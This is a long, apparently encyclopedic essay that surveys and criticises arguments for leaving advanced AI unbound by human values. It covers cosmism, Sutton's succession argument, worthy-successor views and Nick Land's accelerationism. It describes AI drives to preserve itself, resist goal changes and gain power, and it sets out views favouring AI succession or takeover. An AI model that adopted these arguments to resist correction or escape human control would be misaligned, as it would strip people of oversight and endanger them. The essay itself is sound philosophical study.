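# Arguments that advanced optimizers should not be bound to human values

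## What it means to bind an optimizer to human values

Most AI safety research assumes that people should keep powerful AI systems answerable to human values. A minority of philosophers, technologists and essayists hold instead that a sufficiently capable mind should set its own goals, even if humanity then loses control of the future or disappears. Some of them also endorse successionism, the view that artificial minds should, or may rightly, replace humanity. Others have no particular wish for humanity to be replaced and object only to binding AI to human values.

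In this debate, binding an optimizer means making or keeping its goals subject to human values. Engineers might design the goal into the system, train it by rewarding the behaviour they want, or keep control through the power to correct it or switch it off. Much of the disagreement over whether they should do so depends on what each side means by "optimizer", "human values" and "should".

### Optimizers, goals and drives

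An optimizer is any system that selects actions or designs by how well they bring about some outcome. A simple example is a chess program that searches through possible moves and plays the one most likely to win. Definitions vary, and *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) reserves the word for systems that search internally for options that score high on an objective represented within the system. A bottle cap holds water in very well, but it isn't an optimizer under this definition because it doesn't search for anything. The optimizer was the person who looked through possible designs and picked that one.

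Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, measures optimization by results. He ranks every possible outcome by the system's preferences and calculates what fraction rank at least as high as the outcome the system achieved. A smaller fraction means more optimization, so an outcome in the top millionth counts as about 20 bits, the base-two logarithm of a million. The measure doesn't require a mind, so it could apply to natural selection or a market as well as to a robot. This broader usage is more useful for this debate because several of the arguments against binding concern whole economies or lineages of machines.

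A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to reach another goal. "Wants" here describes a pattern in what the system selects and doesn't imply feelings. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) gives the example of a machine whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. The machine would also want faster processors, but only because they would help it calculate more decimals.

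Faster processors and continued existence would also help with many other final goals. Instrumental goals like these are usually called "basic AI drives", after *The basic AI drives* (2008) by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. His later post, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), illustrates them with chess. A robot built to play good chess has a reason to stay on, because it can't play when it's switched off. By the same logic, it has a reason to gather resources, copy itself, improve its algorithms and resist any change to its goal. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro expects the robot to resist if someone tries to make it care about checkers as well, because it would end up playing less chess.

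Omohundro allows that a designer can counteract these tendencies and that there are exceptions, such as a system whose goal is to turn itself off. Bostrom accepts the underlying idea but finds the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, but people with very different aims all do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with those aims.

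The tendency to preserve one's goals matters most for binding. If it works as Omohundro describes, an optimizer that already has some other final goal will treat a later attempt to bind it as an obstacle. People would have to bind it early or build in a willingness to accept correction.

### Obeying humans, sharing their values, being good for them

"Human values" is the vaguest of these terms. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six things designers might align a machine with: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences (what the person's behaviour shows), informed preferences (what the person would want if rational and well informed), interests, or values. The field has not settled on one. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) notes that researchers still rarely address the difference between values and preferences explicitly, and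 that the popular target of "helpful, honest, and harmless" AI mixes usefulness with moral standards.

A coarser division is enough for the question of whether to bind an optimizer at all. An optimizer might obey humans, doing what they say or what they mean and letting them correct it. It might share human values, wanting for their own sake the things people want for their own sake. Or it might be good for humans, improving their lives whatever its motives. Gabriel's two kinds of preference fall somewhere between obedience and shared values, and exactly where matters little for this question.

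An optimizer can meet any one of these conditions and fail the others. Gabriel gives the example of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. Whatever granted the wish obeyed Midas perfectly, but it didn't benefit him and showed no grasp of what he cared about.

Bostrom's pi-calculating machine can be good for humans without sharing any of their values. If promoting human welfare is the surest way for it to calculate more decimals of pi, people flourish for as long as that remains true. Once it expects to calculate more decimals by destroying humanity, Bostrom writes, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn".

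*Should The Future Be Human?* (Scott Alexander, 2024) describes a future in which artificial minds and cyborgs care about much of what people care about but take orders from no one. They settle the galaxy, make art, argue about philosophy and remember their human forebears fondly, while humans stay behind on Earth or die out. Whether their rise is good for humans depends on which of these happens to humans, and how.

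Agents that share values can still come into conflict. Two parents who each put their own children first have the same values in one sense, but may fight over the last place in a lifeboat because of it. Similarly, a machine that faithfully copied people's loyalty to their own kind might be loyal to other machines rather than to humans.

One can therefore argue against obedience without opposing binding, as Gabriel does when he calls for limits on obedience because people's intentions can be misinformed or malicious. Conversely, a writer who welcomes artificial successors because they will carry art and curiosity further than humans could is at least hoping that those successors will share values with humans. Supporters and opponents of binding may also agree more than they expect about whose values count. Gabriel contrasts a minimalist aim, tethering AI to "some plausible schema of human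 value", with a maximalist one, aligning it with the correct or best scheme. He raises the question of nonhuman interests without settling it, but if the best scheme gives full weight to every sentient creature, a machine bound to it might not favour humans at all.

### Prediction, permission and obligation

Someone who opposes binding may be making any of three claims. The first is a prediction that nobody will manage to keep advanced optimizers bound. The second is that it is morally permissible to leave them unbound. The third, and most demanding, is that people are morally obligated to leave them unbound.

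Human evolution, which Hubinger and colleagues use as an analogy for machine learning, shows how far apart these can lie. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes. It produced brains with goals of their own, and people now put little value on how common their genes become; many decide to have no children. Someone who had predicted that selection would fail to hold human minds to its own criterion would have been right. Most people would add that childlessness is permissible. Hardly anyone concludes that everybody ought to be childless. (The analogy is imperfect in one respect that matters here: evolution has no interests for anyone to betray, and humanity does.)

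If people ought to leave optimizers unbound, then they are also permitted to. The prediction that optimizers will not stay bound implies neither the obligation nor the permission. It does have some bearing on permission, because "ought" implies "can". If nobody can keep optimizers bound, then nobody has a duty to succeed at it. But people would still have related duties, such as delaying the loss of control, binding the machines for as long as they can, or not building them at all, just as doctors have reason to treat patients who will all eventually die.

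In practice, people often make these claims together. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement begun in 2022, defends accelerating technology by appeal to thermodynamics. According to the press account that Alexander quotes, its website describes "technocapitalistic progress" as inevitable and also expresses the wish to accelerate it. That wish needs a different kind of reason, because inevitability is only a claim about what will happen.

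The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the classic statement of the gap between facts and values. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he observed that moral writers reason about what is the case and then, without comment, begin to say what ought to be the case. He called this step "altogether inconceivable" as a deduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* describes a long dispute over what he meant. On the reading that dominated the twentieth century, no conclusion about value follows validly from purely factual premises. Other interpreters think he meant something narrower, for example that people could not have formed moral ideas without feelings of approval and disapproval, but that once they have those ideas, they may infer particular moral conclusions from facts.

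On either reading, the argument needs more than facts. For example, someone might argue that competition will favour machines that answer to nobody, so people should stop trying to make machines answer to them. This argument needs a further premise, perhaps that people should help along whatever competition favours. That premise might be defensible, but evidence about competition doesn't support it.

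Those who favour binding face the same gap between what people value and what machines ought to do. The argument "People value the survival of humanity, so machines ought to protect it" does not justify the move from one to the other. Gabriel applies this point to AI, arguing that designers cannot make a system ethical just by having it learn from people's existing choices, because people could be mistaken.

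### Intelligence, motives and moral facts

Hume also held that reason alone never moves anyone to act. People use reason to find the means to their ends, but the ends themselves can come only from passions. This is why he said it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's own finger.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the modern relative of this view. It holds that "more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more ...". By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. The "more or less" allows for exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a highly intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

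The thesis does not depend on Hume being right about motivation. Bostrom argues that even if some beliefs do move people on their own, an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override them, or might become extremely intelligent without ever forming them. The thesis concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely or easy to build. Stronger versions exist, and some critics think that goals shift as intelligence grows.

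Those critics sometimes rest their hopes on moral truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) defines moral realism as the view that moral claims purport to report facts and that at least some of them are true. Many realists add that the facts hold whatever anyone thinks or wants, though this addition is hard to state precisely. The same encyclopedia's *Moral Anti-Realism* gives the example of cars, which exist only because minds designed them but go on existing whatever anyone thinks. The dispute over binding still concerns this stronger version, since a moral truth that depended on human attitudes would have no obvious authority over a machine with different ones.

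Anti-realists deny that there are such facts. Some, called non-cognitivists, think that moral claims express attitudes rather than describe anything. Others, called error theorists, think that moral claims are meant to describe something but that none of them is true. On the stronger definition of realism, people who think that moral truths exist but depend on what someone thinks or wants also count as anti-realists.

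*Moral Realism* (Sayre-McCord, 2015), an earlier edition of the encyclopedia entry, introduces motivational internalism as one common proposal about how moral claims are bound up with motivation. According to internalists, anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right has some motivation to do it. That motivation need not prevail, so a man who judges that he ought to tell the truth may still lie. Internalism rules out only the man who sincerely makes that judgement and has no motivation to act on it. If realism and internalism are both true, a mind that discovered the moral facts would be motivated by them at least a little, without anyone having to bind it.

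### Five arguments against binding, and the case on the other side

Cosmists hold that humanity's purpose in a cosmic process is to build minds greater than ours. The British philosopher Nick Land argues that intelligence is its own end. He is behind much of accelerationism, the view that people should speed up the joint growth of technology and markets and not steer it by human ends. Effective accelerationists say that the growth of intelligence and technology continues a tendency of the physical universe, and that people should help it along. Some utilitarians argue that only how well lives go matters morally, whoever lives them, so replacing humans with minds that live better lives could be an improvement. Some philosophers of rational autonomy maintain that a mind able to reason about its own ends should choose them itself.

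Partiality towards humanity, the view that people may favour the survival and values of their own kind, is opposed to all five. Critics call this preference speciesism, arguing that it gives a being more moral weight merely because of its species.

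## Machine minds as the next stage of cosmic evolution

Cosmists place thinking machines at the end of a sequence that runs from lifeless matter to life to human culture, and they want people to help that sequence along. The roboticist Hans Moravec, the AI researchers Hugo de Garis and Ben Goertzel, and more recently the computer scientist Richard Sutton have all defended some version of this view. All four expect minds far beyond human ones, but they disagree about whether humans will survive them and whether creating them requires human consent.

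### Heirs, gods and patterns

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec argues that genes once determined almost everything about an organism, but humans also inherit a growing body of knowledge stored outside their genes, in brains, libraries and computers. Machines do more of the work of maintaining this knowledge every year. Moravec writes that "our DNA will find itself out of a job" when machines can repair, reproduce and improve themselves without help, because culture will then pass from one generation of machines to the next without human biology.

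Moravec, in *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, allows that robots could quickly "displace us from existence". This alarms him less than it does many people, partly because he regards the robots as progeny, "ourselves in more potent form", and partly because human biology already destroys so much of what people value. Genes survive in children and relatives, but much of what a person has learned dies with them.

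This is reassuring only if the machines inherit something people care about. A lineage of machines that kept human metallurgy and nothing else would still count as a takeover in Moravec's sense, but it's hard to see why anyone would feel like its parent. If the comfort comes from machines carrying something human forward, people have a reason to make sure they do, and making sure of it is already a mild form of binding.

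De Garis cares more about how far the machines would exceed humans than about what they would inherit. He calls a godlike, massively intelligent machine an "artilect", short for artificial intellect. He calls people who want to build artilects Cosmists and their opponents Terrans. In *The Artilect War*, de Garis (2001) explains why he is a Cosmist at heart by imagining an extraterrestrial who visits Earth three billion years ago, finds only bacteria, and alters their DNA so that they can never evolve into many-celled creatures. Plants, animals, Einstein and Beethoven's Ninth would then never exist. De Garis expects his readers to find this tragic, even though the rise of larger organisms "was no picnic for the bacteria". He thinks that never building artilects would be a tragedy of the same kind, and that humans can no more tell what they would be missing than a mouse can study general relativity.

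The story is a good reason not to assume that everything worth having already exists, but it supports less than de Garis wants. The extraterrestrial closes off a branch of evolution forever, whereas people who decline to build artilects this century leave the option open for the next. Bacteria also didn't have to die out for Beethoven to be born. And readers agree that the loss would be tragic because they already know and value music, but nobody yet knows or values what artilects would create. If humans are too limited to recognise those creations, they can't know that they would be worth the sacrifice.

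De Garis also writes that, to Cosmists, one artilect is "worth" a trillion trillion human beings. He doesn't derive this figure there, but it matches a ratio of processing speeds he calculates in a 2008 paper also titled *The Artilect War*. He multiplies the brain's 10¹¹ neurons by 10⁴ connections each and 10 bits per second per connection, which gives 10¹⁶ bits per second. He expects a handheld artilect to reach 10⁴⁰ bits per second, which is 10²⁴ (a trillion trillion) times as fast.

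If one artilect is worth 10²⁴ people, then a one-in-a-hundred-trillion chance of creating one would be worth as much as the lives of ten billion people. De Garis doesn't make this calculation, but anyone who takes the figure literally as a measure of worth has to accept it. Speed is a poor guide to worth, though, since a machine that fast could spend all its time calculating digits of pi.

*A Cosmist Manifesto* (Goertzel, 2010) gives a fuller account of what would make such a future good. Goertzel's central values are joy, growth and choice. In *Joy, Growth and Choice* (2009), an online draft of part of the book, he explains growth as the creation of new patterns that extend old ones, and joy as the feeling of increasing unity. He thinks a cosmos without individuals could have joy and growth, but that choice requires individual minds. He defines none of these values in terms of a species.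 Goertzel says that nobody can prove cosmism correct and that people may adopt it or not.

Goertzel also doubts that humans have a mission. De Garis's Cosmists speak of the "destiny of the human species" as a stepping stone to something higher. Goertzel quotes Arthur C. Clarke's suggestion that humanity's role may be to create God rather than worship him, but drops the assumption that a species has any preconfigured role. This makes his version easier to defend, because he doesn't have to show that the universe has purposes, but it also leaves people who don't share his values with no cosmic reason to give way to them.

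### Whether humans survive, and whether they agree to it

*The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) sets out a plan for the middle of this century that is surprisingly protective of humans. Moravec expects robots to do all the work while people live on taxes from automated companies, a "comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race". Only humans ever have the vote. Designers build a version of corporate law into the robots so that the machines enjoy serving and have no desire to cheat. Moravec thinks there should be "few qualms" about this bondage. People who want to exceed human limits must give up their legal standing as humans, their income and their residence on Earth. In return they get a severance payment and complete freedom in space.

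Although Moravec describes intelligent machines as mind children, he would bind those that stay on Earth with built-in laws. He expects these laws to lose their force in space. When a parent company fails, its research division may be left in orbit without customers, taxes or voters, and it will rewrite itself until the laws hardly matter. In *Superhumanism*, an interview with Platt (1995), Moravec called these abandoned divisions "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". When Platt objected that the whole system seemed unstable, Moravec agreed and said that crafting the machines and the laws that control them would be the most important thing humanity ever does.

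Moravec hopes that this wildlife will be decent, because a reputation for cheating would hurt immortal beings with long memories. But a reputation for fair dealing matters most among those who have something to trade, and retired humans would have little. He also expects stronger entities to eat those that fall behind, and says this may routinely happen to humans who leave Earth too late. According to Platt, Moravec thinks the machine civilisation will eventually absorb Earth too, and considers this both desirable and inevitable. Unlike the emigrants, who chose their risks, the humans who stayed behind for a quiet retirement would not have chosen this.

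De Garis thinks nobody could be certain that artilects wouldn't kill everyone, though he doesn't predict that they will. They might care as little about humans as humans care about a mosquito they swat. By his definition, a Cosmist accepts that risk. He describes himself as publicly Terran and privately Cosmist. He finds accepting the risk painful, and mentions that the Nazis murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz. He wrote the book to warn people, so that humanity could stop the Cosmists "if that is what most human beings choose".

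That is consent by majority, but de Garis doesn't expect it to prevent a war between Cosmists and Terrans, which he predicts will kill billions. One Terran argument he lists is that Cosmists are selfish because they gamble with other people's lives as well as their own. A vote wouldn't fully answer that complaint, since the losing side would face the same risk as the winners. He also rejects the idea that everyone could escape the conflict by merging with machines. People would convert at different rates, and those who hadn't converted would see a person with trillions of times the natural brain capacity as just an "artilect in human disguise".

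Goertzel comes closest to requiring individual consent. He argues that forcibly abolishing humans would violate the value of choice, and that cosmism does not encourage forcing anyone to transform. Humans who decline, whom he calls "legacy humans", may stay as they are so long as they don't diminish the joy, growth and choice of others. But he writes that if humanity's persistence "violently contradicted higher, broader values", those values would take priority. He would choose a joyful, free, growing world without humans over a static, depressing, fascist world of humans.

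The choice between those two worlds is easy. It would be more revealing to compare a fairly happy human world with a somewhat happier one without humans, and Goertzel doesn't say which of those he would choose. He thinks that real conflicts are unlikely because humans will be too weak to interfere much with the minds that come after them, but that weakness does nothing to protect humans from those minds. He concedes that any permanent guarantee of human welfare will be "bloody hard to come by".

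### Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable

The most compact recent argument comes from Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (a method in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards) and winner of the 2024 Turing Award. In September 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, asked him about succession, and he answered with four premises:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, and people don't agree on how the world should be run.
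2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

He concludes from these premises that succession to AI, or to AI-augmented humans, is inevitable. Patel accepted them and the conclusion, but each premise has weaknesses.

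Humanity has no unified authority today, but the argument also requires that people keep failing to coordinate on superintelligence until someone builds it. Countries agreed to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals without a common government. Superintelligence would be far harder to give up because it promises military and commercial advantages, both of which de Garis stresses. But de Garis also thinks a global government is likely to exist by the middle of the century, so even cosmists can't safely assume disunity.

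It's plausible that researchers will eventually understand intelligence. De Garis offers the human body as an existence proof, since nature assembles molecules into intelligent creatures. This shows that matter can be intelligent, but not that anyone will understand how. Sutton's prediction doesn't require that understanding, though, because engineers might breed or train a superintelligence without knowing how it works. De Garis expects something like this. He thinks artilects will be so complex that engineers will have to evolve them, which would also make their behaviour unpredictable. Building a superintelligence this way would matter little for Sutton's prediction but a great deal for his reasons to welcome succession.

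There is little reason to think that the human level is an upper limit. Patel mentions Go, where the program AlphaGo could beat any human and its successor AlphaZero could beat AlphaGo every time. But the claim that "we won't stop" is about what people will decide, so it partly depends on the premise about disunity. If people could agree to stop, they might do so at or before the human level.

The argument depends most on the claim that power goes to the most intelligent, which is also its least secure premise. Whether competition favours intelligence is a large question, but Moravec's scheme already contains a possible counterexample. His retired humans keep the votes and the income although the companies that support them are far more intelligent, because designers made those companies want to serve. If that arrangement could last, the premise would be false. Moravec doubts that it can,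 and Sutton says only that the shift will happen "over time". If humans stayed in charge for another ten thousand years and then lost control, Sutton's prediction would have come true, but most people would think that binding had worked well.

Sutton's conclusion is broad too. It covers a world run by surgically enhanced descendants of today's humans and a world run by machines that have had no contact with humans. He says the possibilities include good and bad outcomes. Even if all his premises are true, they show only that more intelligent beings will eventually hold power, not when this will happen, what those beings will want or how they will treat people. Binding advanced optimizers to human values could influence all three, so even if succession is inevitable, people could still determine whether their successors share any human values.

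### From prediction to approval

Sutton's premises do not include the claim that succession would be good. This gap is easy to overlook because cosmists often list predictions among their reasons. Three of the six arguments for Cosmism in de Garis's 2008 paper are predictions that human curiosity, economic momentum and military momentum will each make artilects very hard or impossible to stop. All three predictions could be true even if artilects were a catastrophe.

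Sutton offers separate reasons to "think positively" about succession. One is that people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, so working out how intelligence operates would be a great success for science and the humanities. It would be, but that understanding wouldn't commit anyone to bringing about succession, just as working out how smallpox spreads was a great achievement that didn't commit scientists to spreading it.

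He then asks people to set aside their human perspective and take the point of view of the universe. From there he sees four great stages, in which dust forms stars, stars make planets, planets give rise to life, and life now gives rise to designed entities. He thinks people should be proud of bringing about this transition.

The trouble is that this puts things in order of time, and a later stage isn't automatically a better one. Sutton doesn't explain why planets are an improvement on stars. The natural explanation is that planets made life possible, and that some living things can enjoy and understand the world. That's a sensible answer, but it judges a stage by what it contains, so designed entities would have to pass the same test. A world of machines that enjoyed nothing and cared about nothing would be a new stage and a step down. (Effective accelerationists look to thermodynamics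 for a reason to favour the direction of travel.)

Sutton comes closer to explaining what is valuable about the new stage in his account of design. He says that plants, animals and people are replicators. Parents can make an intelligent child without understanding how its intelligence works. He expects that people will understand the minds they design and can change them in new ways and at new speeds. Eventually, he says, AIs will design other AIs, and replication may stop altogether.

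The possibility of building minds without understanding them weakens Sutton's argument. Patel describes AIs as "entities we don't fully understand", and Sutton's preferred approach, agents that learn from their own experience instead of from human knowledge, doesn't obviously help. Engineers would design the learning method, but experience would shape much of what the agent came to know and do, which is closer to raising a child than to designing a bridge. And if Sutton is right that people will understand these minds well enough to change them, people should also be able to give them values, which makes binding them to human values look more feasible.

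Earlier in the interview, Sutton himself worries about minds losing their values. He imagines an AI that sends out copies of itself to learn and then absorbs what they bring back. He says it would have to be careful, because the new material could contain "hidden goals" that warp it or take it over. A civilisation that lets superintelligent machines into its institutions faces a similar danger, so if caution is reasonable for the AI, it seems reasonable for the civilisation too.

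Sutton says people can choose to regard AIs as offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to see them as "not us" and be horrified. He finds it odd that something people feel so strongly about could be a choice. But if it is one, people still need a reason to choose pride. Patel replies that even if AIs were fully part of the human family, that wouldn't settle whether to hand them power. Nazis were humans, and anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would be quite concerned about handing power to them. This objection is hard to dismiss as prejudice against machines, because it applies a standard to AIs that people already apply to one another.

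Sutton answered that most people have never had much influence over who controls atom bombs or nation states. He also considers the present state of the world "pretty bad", so he is open to change. Patel said that someone fed up with the tsar in 1900s Russia would still have wanted to know what kind of change was on offer, since the Bolshevik Revolution was a change too. Sutton's point about influence has some merit, because people with no say in their government would not lose any if a machine took it over. But they could lose everything else, and their government being bad is not a reason to accept another without knowing what it would be like.

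Sutton also warns against entitlement, the feeling that things should always go well for humans because they were here first. He asks how much control one species on one planet should have over the future. He calls it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go one's own way, because other people want different futures and conflict follows. He would rather people worked on their own local goals, such as their families.

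This is reasonable advice against trying to dictate the next million years, but it has much less force against the modest wish to go on living. People who devote themselves to their families are counting on a future in which those families are safe. Someone who releases an unbound superintelligence also makes a decision about the future for everyone else, many of whom object. By Sutton's own standard, releasing it looks at least as aggressive as binding it.

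In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), the economist Robin Hanson also objects to control. He writes that people who fear AI want to permit only "aligned" systems, by which they mean "totally eternally enslaved or mind-controlled". If the machines have interests of their own, this is a serious objection to making them obey forever. Patel suggested a gentler approach, like that of good parents, who don't decide that their son will be president and their daughter will run Intel, but do try to give their children robust values in case they end up with power. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. Patel doubted it, but said that this doesn't stop people from teaching their children to be honest and to refuse to do harm.

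Sutton seemed to accept this, and added that any change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people". This is a significant concession, because if succession is inevitable, it will also happen to people who refuse it, and for them it won't be voluntary. Sutton could mean that individuals should be free to stay out of it, like Moravec's retirees. But then successors with overwhelming power would have to leave those people alone indefinitely. People would have to build the successors to respect a refusal, or else keep enough power to enforce one. Either would bind the successors in a limited way. Goertzel's respect for choice would also require this.

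### Worthy and unworthy successors

Moravec used the phrase "worthy successor" in a 1991 text for the Ars Electronica festival. He used it again in *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994), writing that humanity will have produced a worthy successor or transformed itself into something new, depending on one's point of view. He does not explain in either passage what would make a successor unworthy.

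The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella builds his view around that question, and he held symposia on it in San Francisco and New York in 2025. He defines a worthy successor as a posthuman intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. At a minimum, the successor must be conscious and must keep developing new abilities and new kinds of experience. He calls this continual development "autopoiesis", or self-creation, a term that Goertzel also borrows from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela.

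Most possible machines would fail this test. Bostrom's pi-calculating machine would fail if it felt nothing, even if it were vastly more intelligent than any human. A conscious mind that enjoyed one unchanging pleasure forever would also fail. Faggella's view therefore doesn't support handing the future to whichever machine arrives first. Someone who holds it has good reason to want AI under control until people can tell a worthy successor from an unworthy one.

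Platt reports that Moravec sidesteps the question of machine consciousness by asking how anyone could prove that a robot isn't conscious if it seems conscious and says it is. That may be a good reason to treat such a robot kindly, but it's a poor reason to give it control of the future, because a machine without conscious experience could pass the same test, and people might be unable to undo the mistake.

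A commenter on the LessWrong post *Alignment and succession* takes a similarly conditional position, arguing that anyone who says what determines value has to allow that replacing humans could turn out to be optimal. The commenter grants that many versions of successionism are obviously bad and that irreversible changes call for great care, but considers it illegitimate to rule out every version now. This position is reasonable, and it is compatible with binding AI for now, because people can hand over control later but may never get it back once they have given it up.

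It's hard to know how many people hold any of these views. De Garis asked audiences at his talks whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might wipe it out. He had expected about 10% to say yes, but usually 40% to 60% did. His audiences had chosen to attend and had just heard him lecture, so their votes are weak evidence of what the public thinks. The question also asked them to accept a risk of extinction, which is much easier than welcoming extinction. *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) describes a Silicon Valley dinner at which, according to a guest, the host told a group of AI workers that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically. The host expected people to upload their minds instead. This is one second-hand anecdote, and many people who hope to upload themselves want to survive,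 not to be replaced.

### The premises the cosmist case needs

To show that people ought to leave advanced minds unbound, and not merely that they will, a cosmist has to defend several claims that Sutton's four premises leave out:

1. Minds greater than ours would make the universe better, and not just contain more processing power or come later in its history. Goertzel's joy, growth and choice are at least the right kind of reason, but they are values that people have to accept before the argument can start.
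2. The minds that people would actually build without binding them would have these good qualities. The bacteria story doesn't establish this, and Faggella's conditions show how easily a machine could lack them.
3. Binding would prevent those qualities or seriously reduce them. This is more plausible for permanent obedience than for shared values. Joy, growth and choice are themselves things that many humans value, so a designer who tried to build them into a machine would be binding it.
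4. The gain would justify the risk to people who never agreed to it. De Garis would put the matter to humanity as a whole, while Goertzel and Sutton want individuals to be free to refuse. A cosmist who takes that freedom seriously needs successors that will honour a refusal even when nobody can make them.

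## Nick Land's argument that intelligence is its own end

Cosmists such as Goertzel defend greater minds by pointing to the joy or new patterns those minds would bring. Nick Land thinks greater intelligence needs no such defence. He argues that anyone who asks what intelligence is for is already thinking, and that this commits them to trusting thought above everything else.

Land came to this view through accelerationism. In *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, he argues that capitalism consists in constantly destroying and replacing its own arrangements, so no revolution from outside could change it more thoroughly. Unlike pro-capitalist accelerationists such as Land, Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams tried to turn accelerationism against capitalism in a left-wing manifesto in 2013.

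He had long expected the process to leave people behind. In 1994 he wrote, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future", a line d'Ancona quotes in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*. He now has readers in Silicon Valley. The technology investor Marc Andreessen lists him as a "patron saint" of his thinking, according to The Spectator's *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’*.

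Land made his case about AI on the blog Xenosystems, which was later published as a book. Most of the argument is in three posts, "Against Orthogonality", "Will-to-Think" and "Pythia Unbound", where he argues against people who treat intelligence as a tool for pursuing values that come from somewhere else.

### How a means could become the only end

Land starts from a premise his opponents accept, that an agent with almost any final goal has reason to want self-preservation, efficiency, resources and creativity. He lists these basic drives in "Against Orthogonality". The blogger Malcolm Pollack, in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, calls this premise irrefutable, since anyone who wants to read *Hamlet* has to learn to read.

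Land then claims that "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental ..." A terminal value is a final goal, and hypertrophy is overgrowth. Parental love is an example. Caring for offspring helped animals spread their genes, and parents now want their children to do well for its own sake. Pollack thinks Land may be right that loyalty, justice and other apparently higher values all arose this way.

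From this Land concludes that the basic drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes". Some people object that humanity is doomed if advanced machines follow only these drives. Land replies that this is no reason to think he is wrong. He is right about that, because a claim about what goals machines will have can be true even if its consequences are terrible. But anyone who believes the claim has an excellent reason not to build the machines.

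Land considers the improvement of intelligence the greatest of the drives. A machine that makes itself more intelligent gets better at doing so again, and its added intelligence helps with every other drive too. Book Summaries' *Anthropol*, an unsigned summary of a seminar Land gave in 2015, contrasts this with the paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical machine whose only final goal is to make paperclips. Making paperclips doesn't make the machine smarter, and Land finds this peculiar in a story about runaway intelligence. It seems less peculiar next to ordinary cases of means and ends, such as woodcutters sharpening their axes even though sharpening doesn't fell any trees.

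### Whether a value's origin settles its authority

Even if Land's history is entirely right, a father who learns that parental love spread because it helped to spread genes still wants his daughter to be happy, as he did before. He hasn't discovered that he only ever wanted to spread his genes. Land's word "hypertrophy" describes a means that has grown into an end. So his history explains how love became a final value, which is an odd reason to deny that it is one.

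Like love, thinking evolved because it helped animals survive and reproduce, and humans later came to enjoy uses of it such as mathematics. So if an evolutionary origin discredits love, it discredits the love of thinking just as much.

Land could reply that only some animals feel parental love, whereas nearly any agent would have a use for more intelligence. This difference shows only that the basic drives are widespread. Nearly everybody who works wants money, but they want it for very different reasons, and its wide appeal doesn't show that it is the only thing they really want.

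The drives are widespread because they serve many other goals. A machine with no other goals would have no use for a faster processor. A drive can persist after the goal it once served is gone, so a machine could end up wanting intelligence for its own sake. Intelligence would then be a final value, just as parental love is, and Land would still need to explain why it matters more than other final values.

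Land's list in "Against Orthogonality" also omits an important drive, the tendency to preserve one's own goals. Book Summaries includes it among the basic drives that Land discussed in the seminar. But an agent can't have this drive unless it has some other goal to protect. So if preserving its goals is one of an agent's real purposes, the basic drives can't be its only purposes.

It's also unclear why intelligence should come first among them. In another post, "Monkey Business", Land describes modern capitalism as "maximization of resources folding into itself". This process feeds itself too, since more resources help a machine get more resources, just as more intelligence helps it get more intelligence. Land would probably say that in advanced capitalism these are the same process, but resources can accumulate without intelligence growing. A swarm of simple self-copying mining machines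 could strip a planet without understanding anything, and someone who thinks self-feeding growth is what matters has no obvious reason to value the swarm less for that.

Land also argues more broadly that looking outside nature for "sovereign purposes" has no prospect of success. Pollack calls this a statement of faith, since Land can't know it. He adds that if Land is right, people are free to choose whatever goals they like, including the health and happiness of human societies. He thinks the only alternative is to put God at the top of the hierarchy of purposes. Many moral realists would disagree, but Pollack's reply to Land doesn't depend on that claim. If nature prescribes no goals, it doesn't prescribe maximising intelligence. And people who love their children needn't look outside nature for a purpose, because they and their love are part of it.

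### What Land means by intelligence

Land uses "intelligence" to mean more than the skill at prediction and planning that Bostrom has in mind. In "Stupid Monsters" he says that advanced intelligence must reflect on its own will and that its thinking is always also "an action upon itself". A truly intelligent machine would therefore examine the goal of making paperclips as well as look for better ways to make them. He points out that evolution failed to keep humans devoted to spreading their genes, and expects human designers to do no better with machines.

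So part of the dispute is about what "intelligent" means. If a system has to question its goals to count as intelligent, then a paperclip maximizer isn't intelligent, however good it is at physics, engineering and war. But refusing to call it intelligent wouldn't make it less dangerous. People would still need to know whether a system with those skills could keep a pointless goal, and defining intelligence this way doesn't settle that.

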